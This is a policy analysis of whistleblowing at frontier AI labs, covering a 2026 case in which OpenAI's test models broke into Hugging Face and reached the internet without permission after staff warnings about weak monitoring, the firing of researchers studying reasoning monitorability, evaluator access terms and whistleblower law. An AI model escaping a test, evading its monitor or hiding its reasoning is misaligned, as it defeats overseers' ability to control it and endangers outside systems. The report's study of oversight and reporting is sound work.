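In December 2025, Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy that covers only reports that the company isn't following its own safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), Anthropic handled other misconduct under policies it had not released.

An Anthropic employee can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside service. The report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if it concerns the officer's behaviour. Organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models also seem to be able to use the channel, though AIWI wanted to confirm this. The officer knows the rules and can probably act on a report quickly. But he is also responsible for putting those rules into practice, so he may find it awkward to uphold a complaint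 that Anthropic has broken them.

A researcher at Anthropic could use this channel to report the badly monitored test only if the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) required someone to monitor it. She would have to check the current version, because Anthropic revises the policy often and had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. If a revision drops a requirement, staff can no longer use this channel to report the company for ignoring it.

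Anthropic also promised to check whether it follows the reporting policy, through "ongoing monitoring, and both internal and external reviews". AIWI thought this was the first such commitment by a frontier lab, and praised Anthropic for publishing the policy without a scandal or pressure from regulators. Anthropic deserves some credit for that, although California had passed its law on AI whistleblowers less than three months earlier.

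### What the other companies publish

In January 2026, AIWI still counted Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among the companies that hadn't published their whistleblowing policies. Google DeepMind had told the Future of Life Institute that Google's general code of conduct was public and that several internal policies also covered the subject. xAI said it kept its policy private because it "only applies to xAI employees" (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Survey Responses 01*, 2025). Most staff policies apply only to employees, so this doesn't explain why outsiders shouldn't read xAI's. Neither Meta nor Google's parent company, Alphabet, replied when Transformer asked whether they would publish their policies (*Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*).

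The table combines what AIWI found in public with what the companies told the Future of Life Institute about their policies in November 2025.

| Company | What outsiders could read by January 2026 | Concerns the company said it covered | Anonymous reports, by its own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A full policy | Illegal acts, breaches of its safety framework, other credible dangers, pressure to keep quiet | Yes, with technical safeguards and a confidentiality promise |
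| Anthropic | A policy on breaches of its scaling rules | The same, plus misleading statements about what its AI can do | Yes, with technical safeguards and a confidentiality promise |
| Google DeepMind | Google's general code of conduct | The same as Anthropic | Yes, with technical safeguards |
| xAI | No policy | Illegal acts only | Yes, with no technical safeguards specified |
| Meta | No full policy | No answer | No answer |

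By its own account, xAI had no policy for an employee who had found a serious danger that broke no law. The other companies gave fuller answers, but these are harder to assess. All four that responded said that their investigators could open an inquiry without management's approval, even into senior managers. Two months later, OpenAI published a policy under which a report about AI safety doesn't lead to a formal investigation. OpenAI's survey answer and its policy may both be accurate, since it does investigate misconduct, but nobody could have learned from the survey that it handles safety reports differently. The policies that outsiders haven't seen might contain similar exceptions.

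### Publishing the results as well

AIWI began a campaign called Publish Your Policies in July 2025, with more than 35 supporters, including Transparency International, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. At Level 1, AIWI asks companies to publish their whole policy, with enough detail for outsiders to judge whom it protects and how investigations work. At Level 2, it asks for evidence of how the policy works in practice, such as how many reports the company received and resolved, how many people complained of retaliation, and what share of those who reported had since left.

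No frontier lab had reached Level 2 when AIWI made its ratings. Anthropic had come closest, by giving METR some informal information about how staff used its channel. Companies in other industries publish more. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54 per cent of which released statistics on their whistleblowing cases.

AIWI accepts that a good policy doesn't prove that anyone acts on reports. Managers can ignore the procedure or punish people informally, and investigators may not understand the problem. *Call on AI Companies*, the post that launched the campaign, gives the example of a company that sends reports to an HR department that doesn't know how to handle them. An employee who reports that an agent has found a way around its monitor might well get a sympathetic reply but no action.

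The outcome figures would also need careful reading. Suppose a lab with 3,000 staff announces that it received two safety reports last year. It may have had few problems, or people may have been afraid to report them. AIWI cites research on nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American firms, which found that companies with more reports tended to face fewer and smaller government fines. If a fifth of the lab's staff said in an anonymous survey that they had kept a serious concern to themselves, two reports would look like a bad sign.

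At least one company seems to dislike the campaign. Karl Koch, who helped found AIWI, told Transformer that an AI company he wouldn't name had sent the group a cease-and-desist letter. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, Koch and two co-authors argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that a company under voluntary rules "shares only what it wants and hides the rest". Level 2 would reduce this problem, but the company would still compile the figures and could leave things out unless someone independent audited them.

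### The warnings about monitoring

Without such figures, the best evidence about OpenAI's internal channels comes from a case that became public. Months before the company's models broke into Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives that nobody was properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures in response.

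Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman reported this in The New York Times on 29 September 2026, and DT Next carries the full text under the title *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The reporters had seen the messages. Two employees also told them that staff had been raising similar concerns for months, and that managers dismissed these or acted on them too slowly. This broader claim is harder to check. The Times disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

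Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the paper that the company took all security reports seriously and had internal channels for them. He said it was strengthening security in research and testing and recognised "a need to move faster". These statements do not contradict the account of the emails.

Members of Congress had already been asking OpenAI about its security failures. On 2 September, Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, complained that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had been open enough in its reply (*Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026). He and 19 colleagues wrote to OpenAI again in October, after the Times article. They pointed out that the company's 31 August reply hadn't mentioned the employees' warnings (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, 2026).

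The case is fair evidence of how well the route OpenAI recommends first works. OpenAI tells staff in the policy that they can often best raise safety concerns through "normal business channels", and the two employees told people with the power to change the test, in writing and well in advance. It isn't clear whether they also contacted Compliance or used the Integrity Line. If they didn't, the case isn't evidence of how well the formal procedure works.

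The formal procedure might not have helped them much. Compliance would have asked whether the right people had made the decision with enough information. The executives had the authority to run the tests, had read the warning and had given a reason for going ahead. A reviewer could therefore have followed the policy exactly and closed the case without changing the monitoring.

Taking a complaint to the board doesn't guarantee a solution either. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026) relays a Reuters report in which five people said that staff had warned about weak internal security for years and that the concerns had reached executives and the board. One complaint was that too many employees could read technical details of projects they didn't work on. OpenAI replied that it kept its most sensitive projects in separate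 systems with restricted access.

A written warning can still matter after a company ignores it. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Gary Marcus (2026), a longstanding critic of the industry, predicted that anyone who sued OpenAI over the attacks would make the Times headline their first exhibit. Executives who expect a warning to be used against them in court may handle the next one more carefully. They may also discourage people from putting warnings in writing, which would make matters worse.

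### What a working channel would have done

To get a better answer, the two employees needed someone who wasn't responsible for the release date to judge their complaint. That person would have asked whether the monitoring was good enough for these models and this test and whether the executives knew about the gap, and would have needed the power to stop the test for a few days. OpenAI already has a Safety Advisory Group and a board committee that could do this, but under the policy, Compliance decides whether they hear about a complaint.

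The answer would also have had to come quickly. If an employee had reported the security alarm of 27 June as misconduct that same day, OpenAI would have aimed, under the policy, to acknowledge the report by 30 June and send an update by 27 July. But the break-in was over by 13 July. The company has no such deadline for reports about AI safety. A channel for concerns about tests that are already running needs someone on call who can reply within hours, with a fuller review afterwards.

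A good refusal would have included a condition for changing course. The executives could have written that they would accept the gap in monitoring for now, but would pause the test if any agent reached the internet without permission. When OpenAI's staff saw agents do that in May, the condition would have required a pause, without anyone having to argue the original concern again. Whoever ran the channel would also have needed to keep the earlier warnings on file and show them to the people who examined the June alarm. Each sign may have looked tolerable alone, as the alarm did to the on-call staff, but together they would have been harder to dismiss.

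All this would slow testing. If employees raised 50 concerns a year and each one stopped a test for two days, the company would lose 100 days of testing, much of it over problems that turned out to be harmless. An independent reviewer who paused tests for only the ten most serious concerns would reduce that to 20 days. Outsiders also don't know how many other warnings OpenAI's executives received that spring, or how many of those they were right to ignore.

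Some evidence suggests that better monitoring would have helped. Constantin reported that OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with its new monitors in October, and they flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself on an attack it already understood. The result would also be more informative if we knew how many harmless tests the monitors would interrupt. Thirty hours would be enough time to stop an agent if somebody read the alert and had permission to act on it.

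On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, who will work with some of its internal systems and speak to its researchers. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. An employee whose manager has dismissed her warning about monitoring could therefore suggest where Apollo might look, as long as OpenAI's authorisation covers the conversation.

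## Where outside safety work becomes leaking

Evaluators such as METR can't examine a company's unreleased models without talking to its staff, so some employees have to discuss confidential work with outsiders as part of their jobs. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including two whose jobs involved such discussions. The company says all three mishandled sensitive information, which they deny.

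### What the three were working on

Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni studied monitorability, the degree to which people can follow what an AI system is doing by reading its written reasoning. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and someone reading it can sometimes catch a model planning to misbehave. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, the two led a paper urging companies to preserve monitorability. Jasmine Wang, a co-author, helped run the programme at OpenAI that produces safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

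By the summer of 2026, the scratchpads were becoming less informative. Korbak, Wang and Balesni later wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that Korbak had helped investigate why monitorability had fallen in models of the same class as Astra, the company's newest. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that would hide more of the reasoning. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In August, Balesni and some colleagues wrote a similar proposal. He told Journal reporters, whose account Hindustan Times carried, that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also said that OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing the proposal with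 him.

This kind of work is awkward to do discreetly. A company is unlikely to give up a more powerful design unless it believes its rivals will do so too, so someone has to talk to people outside the company. That person must discuss a class of designs without revealing whether their employer is building one.

Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs, so Korbak and Balesni were both dealing with him, on different subjects. Korbak said he communicated with Greenblatt through OpenAI's Slack and Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages after a set time. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, wanted to be sure that outside groups couldn't see the company's intellectual property.

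### The leak inquiry

On 1 September, the technology news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", though he too worried about a race to build models that nobody could monitor. Within weeks, OpenAI told staff that it was investigating the leak.

Security investigators called in Balesni, Korbak, Wang and some others, and asked those three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see Balesni's Signal chats with him. The investigators found that some of the three had set their messages with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them. Korbak wrote that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building.

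Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies leaking confidential information to The Information. The three researchers also deny being the outlet's source, and say they don't know who was. They argue that they had no motive, because the article undermined their attempt to negotiate limits across companies. Their argument is reasonable, although someone worried about a secret design might also want the public to know about it. OpenAI's public statements don't accuse any of the three of giving the story to The Information.

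### The two accounts

The researchers published their letter on 8 October, and OpenAI answered the next day in a statement that Financial Express printed in full. Both sides also spoke to reporters, whose coverage includes *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (KJZZ, an NPR report) and *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

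| Point in dispute | OpenAI | The researchers | Evidence that would help settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive information | All three broke clear policies, and more than once | They never gave confidential information to anyone outside | The investigators' findings, with the messages or documents behind them |
| Contact with outside safety groups | The violations went beyond work with an evaluator | Korbak and Balesni stayed within their jobs, and Balesni kept his managers informed | Written authorisations, and the instructions for staff working with METR |
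| Signal | OpenAI hadn't approved the app, but its use wasn't the only reason | Disappearing messages are ordinary security practice | The rule at the time, and what happened to others who broke it |
| An executive's email | The access itself was not the problem | Wang opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes | Access logs, and her messages to the executive and the IT department |
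| Motive | A breach of trust, and not the raising of concerns | A pretext for punishing people who were outspoken or worked with outsiders | Records of who made the decision, when, and what they had written about the three |

Nobody disputes that Korbak's job involved talking to METR, that he used Signal, or that Wang could read an executive's email because OpenAI had once given her access for recruiting. Both sides also say that companies should preserve monitorability and that outside evaluators should continue their work.

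The accounts may also conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI's reporting policy lists the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct, so an employee could break a rule by sending a harmless message on the wrong app. Korbak could therefore have violated a policy without revealing any secrets. OpenAI may also be right that its general rules were clear, and the researchers may be right that the company was still working out how to apply them to the METR inquiry, which had no precedent.

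But a message on the wrong app, sent to an approved contact, looks like the sort of good-faith mistake that OpenAI says it is "extremely forgiving" about. The dismissals make more sense if something worse happened. OpenAI says there was "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", but hasn't said what it was. The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but didn't connect this to METR. Korbak says the only reason he heard, in a conversation with OpenAI's head of safety, was how he had communicated with METR.

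Wang's dismissal is the hardest to understand. She says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing the executive's email, but that she did so only once, by accident, because her phone had merged the executive's inbox with her own. OpenAI then told the Journal it had no problem with the access itself. Perhaps it objected to what it thought she did with something she read. The researchers' letter mentions a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which they say nobody at OpenAI ever raised with them.

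OpenAI says it generally keeps individual employment matters private. That is a good reason not to publish a personnel file, but it doesn't explain why the company wouldn't give the three researchers its reasons in writing. A lawyer might well advise against it, since a written list could become evidence in a lawsuit. Balesni has publicly invited OpenAI to write to them with any specific concerns. If it did, the researchers could decide whether to publish the letter. Outsiders would learn something if OpenAI refused to write it or the researchers refused to publish it.

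The disappearing messages make the dispute harder to settle. Korbak is right that many people in technology use them, since they limit what a thief or hacker can read on a stolen phone. But they also erase the record that could have cleared him. If the Signal messages are gone, investigators can still read his Slack messages, but they have to rely on his and Greenblatt's accounts for the rest.

### What followed

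Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and he has an obvious interest in the dispute, but it is plausible, because an employee who doesn't know which messages Korbak lost his job over can be sure of keeping her own job only if she sends none. The day before the researchers published their letter, a research leader told OpenAI staff in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. One of these was to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Until OpenAI does that, an engineer who gets a question from METR has to guess whether she may answer it.

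On 12 September, Sam Altman pledged to give evaluators employee-like access. Koch and his co-authors, who support AI whistleblowers, saw a contradiction in OpenAI promising to share information with evaluators and then reportedly firing people for allegedly sharing it. This criticism is fair if the company had authorised what the researchers shared, but OpenAI could punish unauthorised sharing and still keep its pledge.

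On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to Altman about the dismissals. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified firing them (Constantin, 2026, *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*). They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They sent 11 sets of questions and requested answers by 13 November. It isn't clear whether OpenAI met that deadline, and individual members of Congress can't force a company to reply.

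The Democrats called the three "apparent whistleblowers", which doesn't quite fit the researchers' defence. Whistleblowers usually argue that a disclosure was justified, but these researchers say they disclosed nothing confidential. They did raise concerns inside the company, and that may matter more than anything they said to Greenblatt.

Before the dismissals, a group of Republican attorneys general demanded that no one at OpenAI suffer for "any protected whistleblowing activity" or for reporting unlawful or harmful acts by the company, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*.

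California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the attorney general, Rob Bonta, blaming an internal culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of breaking its internal policies and of answering subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. The case may bring internal records into court, but the state is suing under laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, so a judge could decide it without asking why three researchers lost their jobs. A lawsuit by the researchers would raise that question directly, and they could ask the court to order OpenAI to produce the investigation file.

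### Two earlier dismissals

Wang wrote that she and her colleagues were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out "under suspicious circumstances". She may have been thinking of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the superalignment team whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024 along with another researcher, Pavel Izmailov. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* cites a report by The Information that the two were dismissed for allegedly leaking confidential information. Nobody said publicly at the time what the information was, but The Decoder guessed that it concerned Q*, a rumoured reasoning project. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had joined the failed attempt to remove Altman the previous autumn, so people could also suspect a political motive.

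Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June that the alleged leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comments after checking it for anything sensitive. He also said he had angered managers by sending board members a memo about OpenAI's weak security, and that the company told him the memo was part of the reason it fired him. OpenAI has said that his security concerns did not lead to his departure. His account closely resembles Balesni's, since both involve outside safety researchers and a document stripped of secrets. If both men are telling the truth, OpenAI staff had been unsure for more than two years what they could share with outside researchers.

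In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety executive who had opposed a product launch. The company said she had committed sexual discrimination, which she denies. The accusation doesn't involve confidential information, so outsiders can't test it by reading a policy on leaks. Witnesses could confirm or refute it, but they would probably be current employees.

### Why outsiders can't tell

In each of these cases, someone objected to something OpenAI was doing and later lost their job, and OpenAI gave their conduct as the reason. The order of events is weaker evidence than it seems that they lost their jobs for objecting, because raising concerns is part of a safety researcher's job. Suppose a lab has 100 safety researchers, and 90 have raised a concern in the past year. If it fired three at random, there would be about a 73 per cent chance that all three had raised one.

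Comparing people who did the same thing would be more informative. Suppose 12 employees used Signal to talk to evaluators, and six of them were outspoken critics of the company. If OpenAI picked three of the 12 at random to fire, all three would be critics only about 9 per cent of the time. Firing three critics would therefore be suspicious, though not conclusive, since the critics might also have sent the riskiest messages. The investigators called in other people besides Balesni, Korbak and Wang. How OpenAI treated those people, and what it found on their phones, might be better evidence of its motive than any statement so far.

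Managers can also have two motives at once. A director may be sincerely angry that someone used an unapproved app, and less inclined to forgive it because the same person has spent the summer demanding more access for METR. To show retaliation, the researchers would have to establish that OpenAI would have kept a quieter employee who did the same things. Even if OpenAI published a long list of real violations, that wouldn't prove it would have fired a favourite for them.

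OpenAI's silence makes people suspicious because it holds nearly all the relevant records, but it would probably say little whether it had fired the three researchers for being troublesome critics or for seriously betraying its trust. On the public evidence, they have a good complaint about how OpenAI treated them, since it fired them without written reasons. Their claim that it punished them for their views is plausible but unproven.

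### Rules for talking to evaluators

Two weeks after the dismissals, Anthropic published terms for its own staff. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic employees may tell the team whatever they would tell a colleague working on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

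OpenAI had tried a more limited pilot review over the summer, which METR and Redwood Research described on 22 October. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* gives the terms. In November, OpenAI agreed on fuller terms with four assessors, including Apollo Research, whose conditions Mowshowitz quotes.

| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI's pilot with METR and Redwood | OpenAI with Apollo Research |
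|---|---|---|---|
| People and access | Six people, with company computers, office space and internal tools | One from each group, escorted, using devices that never left the building | Six people for four months, with selected models, data and monitoring records |
| Talking to staff | Open by default, with listed exceptions | Some technical staff | Researchers who can provide context |
| What the public gets | METR's own assessments, which Anthropic can't veto | A broad summary of a 61-page report | Two reports, covering methods, conclusions and limits |
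| Redactions | Only in categories set beforehand, and METR may say whether it thinks they were justified | OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had done | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Anthropic's rule is the easiest for an employee to follow. She can assume she may answer a question from METR unless it falls into one of a few categories, whereas in the summer an OpenAI employee had to know whether the company had included her in the pilot. Anthropic doesn't extend these terms to every evaluator. Groups at its lowest level of access, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval before they publish.

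The new terms were tested in November, when METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list which important evidence was missing. Readers have to trust METR's judgement of material they can't see, but they at least know how much the conclusions depend on that trust.

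The exception for architecture is a more serious limit, because it covers the kind of design that Balesni and Greenblatt were worried about. But a company could report the effect of a design and keep the design secret. For example, it could plant 100 known cases of misbehaviour and count how many a monitor catches by reading the model's reasoning. If the monitor caught 90 with the old design and only 60 with the new one, METR would know that misbehaviour had become harder to detect, without learning how the new design works. OpenAI has already released tests of monitorability for others to use. A company couldn't run such a test on a design that exists only on paper, though a design is easiest to abandon at that stage.

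OpenAI's November agreements don't give the four assessors the employee-like access that Altman promised. Mowshowitz points out that they can't read the company's Slack, that OpenAI limits whom they can talk to, and that none of them is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Balesni said that during his last week at the company he saw outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access, and that none of his colleagues had a good answer when he asked why this was necessary after Altman's pledge. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company plans further embedded engagements in the longer term.

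Most of these terms concern what an evaluator may see and publish. Staff also need to know which app to use, who can rule on a doubtful question, and what will happen if they make an honest mistake. Until a company tells them, an employee who works with evaluators can ask for its rules before she starts, with a message to her manager like this one:

> From Monday I'll be talking to two METR researchers every day about the July logs. I plan to discuss what the agents did, what our monitors flagged and who saw the alerts. I won't discuss model architecture or unreleased results. I'd like to use the shared Slack channel for everything, and Signal only to arrange calls. Is any of that a problem? If they raise something I'm not sure about while you're away, who should I ask?

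If her manager refuses to let her use Signal, she loses very little. If he approves the plan, she has a dated record of what the company allowed. She should then follow the plan exactly and keep disappearing messages off. Security investigators could still decide that she had said too much, but they would have to explain which part of the plan she broke.

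## What the law protects, and whom a researcher can tell

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the dangers that worry AI researchers are legal. A researcher who learns that her company broke the law can usually report it to an official, and her employer cannot legally fire her for doing so. She may have no such protection if she reports that nobody watches the company's AI agents at night, because no American law plainly requires anyone to watch them. This section is general information as of early December 2026, not legal advice.

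Congress has usually dealt with gaps like this one industry at a time. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) lists aviation, food safety, nuclear power and mining among the industries with their own whistleblower laws. AI has no such law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of dangers to the public that break no law, but only when government employees make them. In 44 states, a dismissed worker can argue that her firing violated public policy, but Wilson and colleagues say courts have required her to name a specific statute that the employer broke.

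### California

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code protects an employee in any job who reports what she has reasonable cause to believe is a breach of a federal, state or local law or regulation. She may tell a government agency, someone with authority over her, or a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. According to the text reproduced by Tofigh Law, the section protects her even if reporting breaches is part of her job, which matters to people paid to find faults. It also forbids her employer to punish her because it believes she may report something later.

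*CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (Justia, 2024) bars employers from adopting policies that prevent these reports. But it makes an exception for trade secrets, and an employer can still act against someone who reveals them. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if she does so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A researcher who wants to report a danger that breaks no law can't rely on this immunity, so she should describe the danger without explaining how the model works.

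An employee who wins a case under section 1102.5 can recover her lawyers' fees as well as her losses. According to Shouse Law, the employer also faces a civil fine of up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation. That would be a very small sum for a frontier lab.

California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, protects some reports of dangers that break no law (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). The danger must be specific and substantial, and it must come from a "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A fall in the company's share price doesn't count as damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model evading its developer's control.

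SB 53 protects only a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This clearly includes someone who tests models for dangerous abilities and excludes a recruiter. It probably also includes the on-call staff who examined OpenAI's alarm in June 2026, but probably not contractors or a programmer who came across the same alarm by chance.

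A covered employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. These recipients don't include the state's Office of Emergency Services, although SB 53 requires that office to accept reports of safety incidents from the public. A researcher who warned the office about a danger that breaks no law might therefore lack the protection she would have had if she had written to the attorney general.

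If the company punishes a covered employee, she must show that her report contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate reasons. She can ask a court to stop the retaliation while her case continues, and the judge must consider whether the retaliation would discourage her colleagues from speaking up.

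SB 53 also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The company must give the person who reported monthly updates, and must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. It needn't share a report with a director accused in it. Under OpenAI's published policy, Compliance decides whether the board hears about a safety concern, so this requirement could bring the board concerns that Compliance would not have passed on, though a quarterly summary would come too late for a test that starts within days.

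Other employees benefit from SB 53 indirectly. It requires the same large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. It also forbids them to make materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. A lab that breaks a promise in its framework therefore breaks state law, and section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports it.

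This makes their protection depend partly on how much the company chose to promise. Before SB 53 passed, Bullock and Arnold's *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025) warned California against protecting only reports of broken company policies, because companies would then have a reason to adopt weaker policies. SB 53 reduces the problem by requiring a framework and separately protecting reports of catastrophic dangers. But if a company's framework says only that staff will monitor tests "as appropriate", an engineer would have trouble showing that leaving a test unmonitored for one night violated it.

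### New York and Illinois

Two other states give broader protection to people who report dangers that break no law. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects employees, former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job, if they report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They may report it to a supervisor or a public body, including a legislature. They must generally make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body, except in cases such as an imminent and serious danger.

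Illinois, like New York, is an exception among the states, though Sayidali and colleagues treat New York as the only one. Bullock and Arnold cite the Illinois Whistleblower Act, which protects an employee who believes in good faith that her employer's activity poses such a danger to employees or the public.

Both states also have laws aimed at frontier AI developers, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. These laws make some safety practices legal duties, so an employee who reports a breach can rely on her state's general whistleblower law without having to argue about how large the danger is.

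### Misleading investors

Securities law protects people who report fraud, and a false statement about safety can be part of a fraud. Of the two main federal statutes, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected fraud or breaches of securities rules to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. The Dodd-Frank Act covers people who report securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and it can apply to private companies too, since they also sell shares to investors. It offers double back pay to people who suffer retaliation, and a share of the penalties to people whose information leads to a large enough enforcement action.

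In 2018 the Supreme Court decided that Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation covers only people who have already reported to the SEC. A researcher who tells her manager before the SEC and is fired the next day can't use it, though Sarbanes-Oxley may protect her if the company is publicly traded. Under that law, she has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department.

Anthropic's staff gained the protection of Sarbanes-Oxley when the company listed its shares in November 2026. The company must now tell investors about the important risks to its business, so employees have more official statements to compare with what they see at work. If a listed lab states in its annual report that staff monitor every test of a new model around the clock, an employee who knows that nobody reads the alerts after midnight could reasonably believe that the company has misled its shareholders. She would also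 need to explain why shareholders would care. They probably wouldn't care about one unwatched night, but they might if alerts regularly went unread, especially after California sued OpenAI over a model that escaped.

OpenAI employees tried this approach in a complaint to the SEC in July 2024. According to Wilson and colleagues, the employees accused the company of requiring its consent before staff could disclose confidential information to federal authorities. SEC rules forbid such a requirement if it impedes reports to the agency. The employees also argued that OpenAI had misled investors by failing to keep its public safety commitments. Employees of a reckless company that had made no such commitments could not use this second argument.

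### Acting together

The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees who act together over their pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. A group letter objecting to exit agreements that forbid criticism would probably qualify, and so would one asking for protection for people who report hazards at work. A letter like Pacing the Frontier, which asked the government to prepare for a slowdown, is much harder to describe as a complaint about working conditions.

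Labour law, unusually, can protect employees who take their complaint to the press, though it doesn't let them reveal trade secrets. It excludes supervisors, which may rule out a senior researcher who directs a team. An employee has six months to file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, which can order the company to take her back and pay her lost wages.

### Europe and Britain

Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the European Union's AI Act has applied the EU's whistleblowing directive, Directive 2019/1937, to reports of breaches of the Act. The Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. A practice that is legal in the United States may therefore breach the Act.

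The badly monitored test is a hard case even there, because the Act exempts most research and testing done before a model goes on the market. The company could argue that nobody had a duty to watch an unreleased model. An employee could reply that the same weak monitoring affects models already on sale, or that the test reached real systems outside the laboratory. She wouldn't have to win that argument, as long as she had reasonable grounds for it.

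The European AI Office, which supervises these companies, opened a reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it in any of the EU's official languages and remain anonymous while answering the office's questions. Someone employed in San Francisco can also send a report, but European law may not protect her job.

The directive also protects an employee who goes to a journalist after reporting to the authorities, if they took no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. She may go straight to the public if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the danger is imminent or obvious, or that the authorities would probably fail to deal with it.

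British law protects workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is in danger and that reporting it is in the public interest, even if nobody has broken a law. They can tell their employer, a lawyer, or anyone on a government list of official bodies and members of Parliament. A worker who tells a newspaper must meet stricter tests, including that she acted reasonably and not for personal gain. A confidentiality clause can't prevent a disclosure that the law protects. But Britain has no single AI regulator, so a researcher at Google DeepMind in London may struggle to find an official with the power to examine a model.

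### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

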